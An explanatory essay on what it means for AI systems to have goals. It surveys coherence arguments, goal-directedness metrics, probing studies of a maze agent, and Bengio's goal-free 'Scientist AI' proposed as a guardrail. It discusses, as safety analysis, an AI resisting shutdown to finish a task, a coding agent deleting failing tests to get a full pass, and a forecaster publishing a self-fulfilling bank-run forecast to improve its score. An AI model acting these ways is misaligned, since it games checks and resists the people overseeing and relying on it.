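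### A lookup table for tic-tac-toe

A well-known argument that intelligent agents will have long-lasting goals relies on utility functions. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has the drink it started with and three pennies less. A very intelligent agent presumably wouldn't let people exploit it like this. According to theorems in decision theory, an agent whose preferences are free of such cycles and a few similar faults acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The argument's conclusion is that a superintelligent AI would pursue a goal, gather resources for it and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

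The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts the theorems but not the conclusion. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. The robot has no use for money or power, yet its twitching, like any other behaviour, maximises some utility function. Knowing that an AI maximises a utility function is therefore not enough to predict whether it will resist being switched off.

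A 2021 reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the theorems still matter, because an agent with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. This seems right for an agent that already cares about outcomes, such as how many pennies it has, but it doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no such preferences. So the theorems may explain how a system that cares about outcomes gets better at pursuing them, but not why it cares about them.

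Shah gives his own account of the concern in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, where he compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The first reads the rules and the position, works through all possible continuations and picks the best move. The second looks up its move in a table with one entry for each position, at most 3⁹ (19,683) in total. Both play every game identically. But if someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second will lose to almost anyone.

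Shah concludes that to say an agent has a goal is to predict what it will do in new situations. If an AI stopped people from switching it off so that it could finish its task, it might be doing something it had never done before, and an observer could have predicted it only from the goal.

The searching program adapts only because someone gives it the new rules. If the real rules change but the rules it reads stay the same, it will lose too. It also does nothing to stop anyone from closing it mid-game. Its goal generalises further than the missile's, but only within tic-tac-toe, so a program's goal can evidently generalise in one respect and not in others.

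Shah can't say exactly which goals should count. He thinks "human well-being" should and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he knows of no theory that separates them. He also warns against treating a goal as the default explanation for any impressive system. For example, OpenAI Five was a program that learned to play a video game by playing against itself. Someone who knows only that it "wants to win" would not predict, as someone who knows how it was trained could, that it will cope badly with tricks that never came up in training, such as an opponent who stands still to turn invisible. If people call a future AI goal-directed because they have no better model of it, they should be unsure about what that model predicts in extreme cases.

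### Why a model's own text is the wrong place to look

Language models, the most familiar AI systems, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. MacDermott and colleagues warned that knowing how strongly such a model is directed towards the text it writes would tell us little, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a model always picks the token it rates most probable out of 50,000, so its answer to a given prompt never varies. A utility function can assign 1 to exactly those answers and 0 to any others. MEG, which compares a goal's predictions with random choice, then gives the model the maximum score of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, per token. But a broken model that answers every question by repeating the word "the" gets the same score for the goal of repeating "the". In both cases the supposed goal only restates what the model does. Shah makes the same point when he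 says that one could describe the lookup table as trying to follow its own policy.

A useful measurement needs an outcome that the text influences but doesn't fully determine, such as whether the model's program runs. Many different texts can produce a working program, and the same text may work on one computer and fail on another. Attributing the goal of a working program to the model can then give a new prediction, such as that the model will write different code for a different computer.

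Such outcomes are easier to find now that developers connect language models to tools. Software around the model, called the runtime, carries out the commands in the model's text and feeds back the results. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting agent as a text predictor with control added afterwards. On this account, brains developed in the opposite order, since they are mainly for controlling a body and prediction is a by-product.

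### How fully language models use their abilities

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) looks for an outcome of this kind in a simulated world of blocks. It defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. This definition separates effort from success, so a weak chess player who concentrates throughout a game is more goal-directed than a grandmaster who plays carelessly, even if the grandmaster wins.

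Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random and R\* is the best result that its abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Unlike MEG, the score can be negative, as it would be for a mouse that always ran away from its cheese.

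For example, one task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres in height and the tallest pair averages 17. Suppose that a model measures slightly inaccurately, so its towers would average 16.8 if it made full use of its abilities, but they actually average 16.2. The model improves on a random pair by 1.2 centimetres out of a possible 1.8, so its score is about 0.67.

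The difficult part is finding R\*. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones and tested the models on each. In the tower task, a model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. They first asked the model only for the height of a single block and recorded the error in its answer. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors from that record to the real heights and choosing the two blocks that then appeared tallest. The average result was their estimate of what the model could do.

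There were four main tasks.

- *Information gathering* is the tower task.
- *Cognitive effort* gives the model the heights and asks it to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways.
- *Plan and execute* also requires the model to build the two towers. There is a 20% chance that a random action replaces the one it chooses, and a 20% chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia appears.
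- The *combined* task is the same, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but seemed to fall somewhat short when measuring blocks was part of a larger task. Most of the other models clearly fell short on at least some tasks.

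Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Its output then included a note that it should probably take several readings of each but would proceed for now, and it built a poor pair of towers. If one block is 9 centimetres high and another is 8, one reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. With nine readings of each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

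Taking fewer readings isn't always a sign of low effort. In a run of the tower task, the same model read each of four blocks once, read the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower. A model doesn't need precise heights for blocks that are obviously too short. But most models that took fewer readings didn't build the best possible tower.

Forgetting in a long conversation doesn't explain much of the result either. The Gemini models usually did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models had to organise the task themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The ranking of the models was similar from task to task, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property of each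 model.

This stable property may not be a lack of goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be pursuing brevity as well as height, so low directedness towards the goal in the prompt can be a sign of directedness towards something else.

A high score also doesn't show that a goal is long-lasting or flexible. A working thermostat would score 1 at keeping a room warm, because it presumably always does as well as its mechanism allows. The study's method is more useful today than its ranking, because the models it tested are now several generations old. Everitt and colleagues also left out the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the simulated world's replies instead of waiting for them.

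### Looking for goals inside a network

Behaviour in a few tasks can fit several goals, so other researchers have tried to infer goal-directedness from a network's internals. In an early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compared policies that do well at some randomly chosen goal with policies chosen at random. They count a policy as more goal-directed if it would turn up much more often in the first group than in the second.

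Researchers generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to tell policies with a goal from other policies. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose an action that left it in the same state. Policies with a goal did this less and kept more states within reach. Earlier research had linked both features to power-seeking, so the classifier seems to have picked up something relevant.

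They also distinguished between goals that are rewarded at nearly every step and those that are rewarded rarely. Unlike a builder paid for each brick, one paid only for a finished house can't ignore the plan. Xu and Rivera expected rare rewards to produce more far-sighted policies. To imitate the two kinds of reward in the language model Llama-2-7B, they trained one version on a single random token from each worked maths problem and another on every token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their internal signals. On models trained with a different set of maths problems, it scored the one-token models highest, models trained on ten tokens lower and the every-token models lowest.

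The classifier therefore detects something that carries over from one set of problems to another, but it may not be goal-directedness. A random token in the middle of a sum isn't much like a distant reward. The one-token model also had far less to learn from each problem, so the classifier may have detected only how much training changed each model. Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary.

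#### A language model in a maze

Raghu Arghal and colleagues went further in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combining tests of behaviour with a search for what the model represents. Their agent, an OpenAI model with public weights called GPT-OSS-20B, saw a map of a square grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The work is part of a project that, according to *Introducing Project Telos*, studies goals in general rather than exact reward functions, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

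The agent's moves were on a shortest path 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Every move was on a shortest path when there were no walls, and two-thirds were in complete mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not just relying on a habit such as going right and down.

A key on the grid did affect the agent's moves, even when the key was useless. When the agent needed a key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, but the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another test, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. A likely reason, they conjecture, is that keys usually mean progress in the games that people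 write about. If so, the key is a little like a flare that diverts a missile, because the agent is responding to something that usually goes with success.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations to see how it represented the grid. This avoids the problem Rajcic and Søgaard had when they tried to use probes to identify tasks from raw weights. The better kind of probe correctly identified about 70% to 75% of squares as wall, open square, agent or goal. Even on the largest grids, its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average.

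Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been right on the map that the probe read from its activations. Some of this agreement must be chance, since one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map. Even so, the agent may have been pursuing its goal with a mistaken map, like a person who walks the wrong way to the station because her map is out of date.

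The probes also found traces of a plan. Before the agent produced its reasoning, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, probes predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42%, but decoded the map of the grid less accurately.

However, information that a probe can read may play no part in choosing the moves. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the agent's activations with activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the agent used those activations to steer, its moves should have fit the new location. Replacing activations in one layer at a time had no effect, and the agent's choices changed only when the researchers replaced them in every layer at once, at certain points in the text. So nobody has found the part of this model that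 works like the missile's seeker.

Two other works address this gap. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, proposes tests in which an experimenter intervenes on a system to see whether it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to have one. The paper offers a framework and a research programme, rather than a set of measurements, for systems ranging from simple physical ones to organisms and language models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports interventions on language models, after which a second model judges whether the text that follows matches the intended sub-goal.

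In the block and maze experiments, researchers gave the model its goal, but choosing a goal is a separate ability. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapted a cognitive science experiment in which participants set their own goals. The models chose differently from people. Even Centaur, a model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments, matched their choices poorly. Good performance on assigned tasks therefore doesn't show that an AI will choose sensible goals when it is allowed to decide what to work on next.

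### A thermostat with a goal and a language model without one

In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the present situation and check whether their actions are working. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he suggests that AI researchers could learn from the increasingly complex kinds of agent that evolved in the lineage leading to humans.

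According to Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, Tomasello concludes that a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent and a large language model is not. The thermostat has a feedback loop, whereas the language model only responds to prompts and does not check what effect its answers have, which makes it "stimulus-driven" regardless of how sophisticated those answers are.

This is a second-hand report from a weak source. According to another page on the same website, You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Tomasello*, he instead likens language models to thermostats, since both differ from living agents. The first version fits better with his view of agents as feedback systems. It also fits his earlier work with colleagues, because Perner and Doherty mention that work's "exemplary thermostat" in their reply to it. They add that a thing can have a goal in this sense without representing it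 internally, as a plant does when it turns towards the light.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett would probably have reversed both verdicts. He denied that a thermostat has a goal, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. His criterion depends on how many different things a system does that only the goal can explain. A language model that answers thousands of kinds of request in different ways, each suited to what the user wants, comes much closer to meeting it. Tomasello's criterion depends instead on whether the system has a feedback loop. People have both the loop and the variety, so the two criteria agree about people but can disagree about machines.

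#### When the model gets a loop

Tomasello's distinction is most convincing for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. Many current systems work differently. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair software that fails 3 of its 40 automatic tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, changes the code and runs the tests again. If 2 still fail, it tries something else. The tests are its sensor, the number of failures is the error, and the changes to the code are the correction. According to Orange Pill Wiki, Tomasello grants that future AI systems might be goal-directed agents if they perceive and act in a virtual environment.

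Those who attribute goals more freely don't need this concession. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper about goals in biology, holds that the lowest forms of intelligence require only persistence and plasticity, and applies this to groups of cells. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls what a thermostat does "a little bit like" wanting. The coding agent easily meets these standards, since it starts from many different faults and keeps going when a repair fails. Incident investigators also attribute goals to agents in practice. METR, which evaluates AI systems, explained a July 2026 incident largely by what the agents seemed to be trying to learn.

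An explanation like METR's can be useful without settling what else the agents would do. The coding agent's behaviour fits at least two goals, making the software work and making the tests pass. Usually the same changes achieve both. But if 3 of the 40 tests fail and the agent has permission to edit them, it can get a full pass by deleting those 3. An agent with the goal of passing tests might do this, while one with the goal of working software would not. As with the missile and the flare, we can find out which goal the system has by putting it in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

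The goal may belong to the model alone or to the model together with its runtime. The model on its own only continues a text. The runtime calls the model repeatedly and usually keeps the instructions in the text it receives at each step. If the runtime drops those instructions, the agent may lose track of the task. A goal of this kind lasts only as long as the text that states it, unless training has also built it into the model. To know how long a goal will last, an observer therefore needs to look at how the system works as well as what it does. *Interrogating artificial agency* similarly concludes that neither architecture nor behaviour alone is enough to show whether an AI system is an agent.

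Part of the disagreement with Tomasello is again about words. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* notes that computer scientists use "agency" in a narrower sense than most people do. For them, a program that turns a steering wheel to keep a car in its lane can be an agent, because it picks the action that scores best.

### Bengio's AI without goals

If long-lasting goals are the danger, developers could try to build advanced AI that has none. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would use the theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would not act in the world. Scientists could use it for research, and it could serve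 as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate was above, say, 1%.

People may not be satisfied with answers alone. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that the features that make agency risky also make it useful. Someone who gives an agent an end goal doesn't have to specify every step in advance, which may be impossible if the situation is uncertain. A reader commenting on Shah's post argues that once some people have goal-directed agents, others may need their own to compete. Another reader replies that systems without goals of their own might be good enough for defence, especially if people build them first.

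People can also easily turn a system that answers questions into an agent. Someone could write a short program that queries Scientist AI for the action most likely to raise a company's share price, carries out that action and repeats the process. The combined system would have a goal, even though Scientist AI itself would still have none. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on controlling what people connect to Scientist AI, as well as on how they build it.

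Nobody knows whether a system without goals could do everything people want from advanced AI. Eric Drexler suggests in his model of "comprehensive AI services" that superintelligence could come from many systems with narrow tasks, without any general agent. But some researchers suspect that general intelligence requires a system to form its own goals. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) calls this question one of the most contested in the field.

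A more basic objection to Bengio's proposal is that, in Tegmark's senses of "goal", no one could build an AI without one. If mousetraps and dishwashers have goals, then so does Scientist AI, because the easiest way to predict its answers is to assume that they will be accurate. If all matter has the goal of raising entropy, then so does the computer that Scientist AI runs on. The proposal makes sense only if "goal" means something that some physical systems have and others lack.

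Counterfactual adaptation implies that the process of training Scientist AI would have a goal, because it would steer the system towards accurate answers. But Bengio's requirement is about the finished system, which must not choose its answers for the sake of their effects.

A forecast about a bank shows the difference. Suppose savers read the forecast and react to it. If it puts the chance of a run at 50%, a run happens half the time. If it puts the chance at 95%, so many savers panic that a run happens 95% of the time. Either forecast would give the correct probability. But a common scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and under this rule the second forecast has a better average score, −0.20 compared with −0.69. A system that chose its answers to get the best score would therefore publish the second forecast and probably ruin the bank.

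A system that estimated the chance of a bank run as if nobody would see its answer would have no reason to prefer the frightening forecast. If someone changed how savers react to forecasts, only a system that took those reactions into account would change its answers, though both systems would turn about the same amount of electricity into heat.
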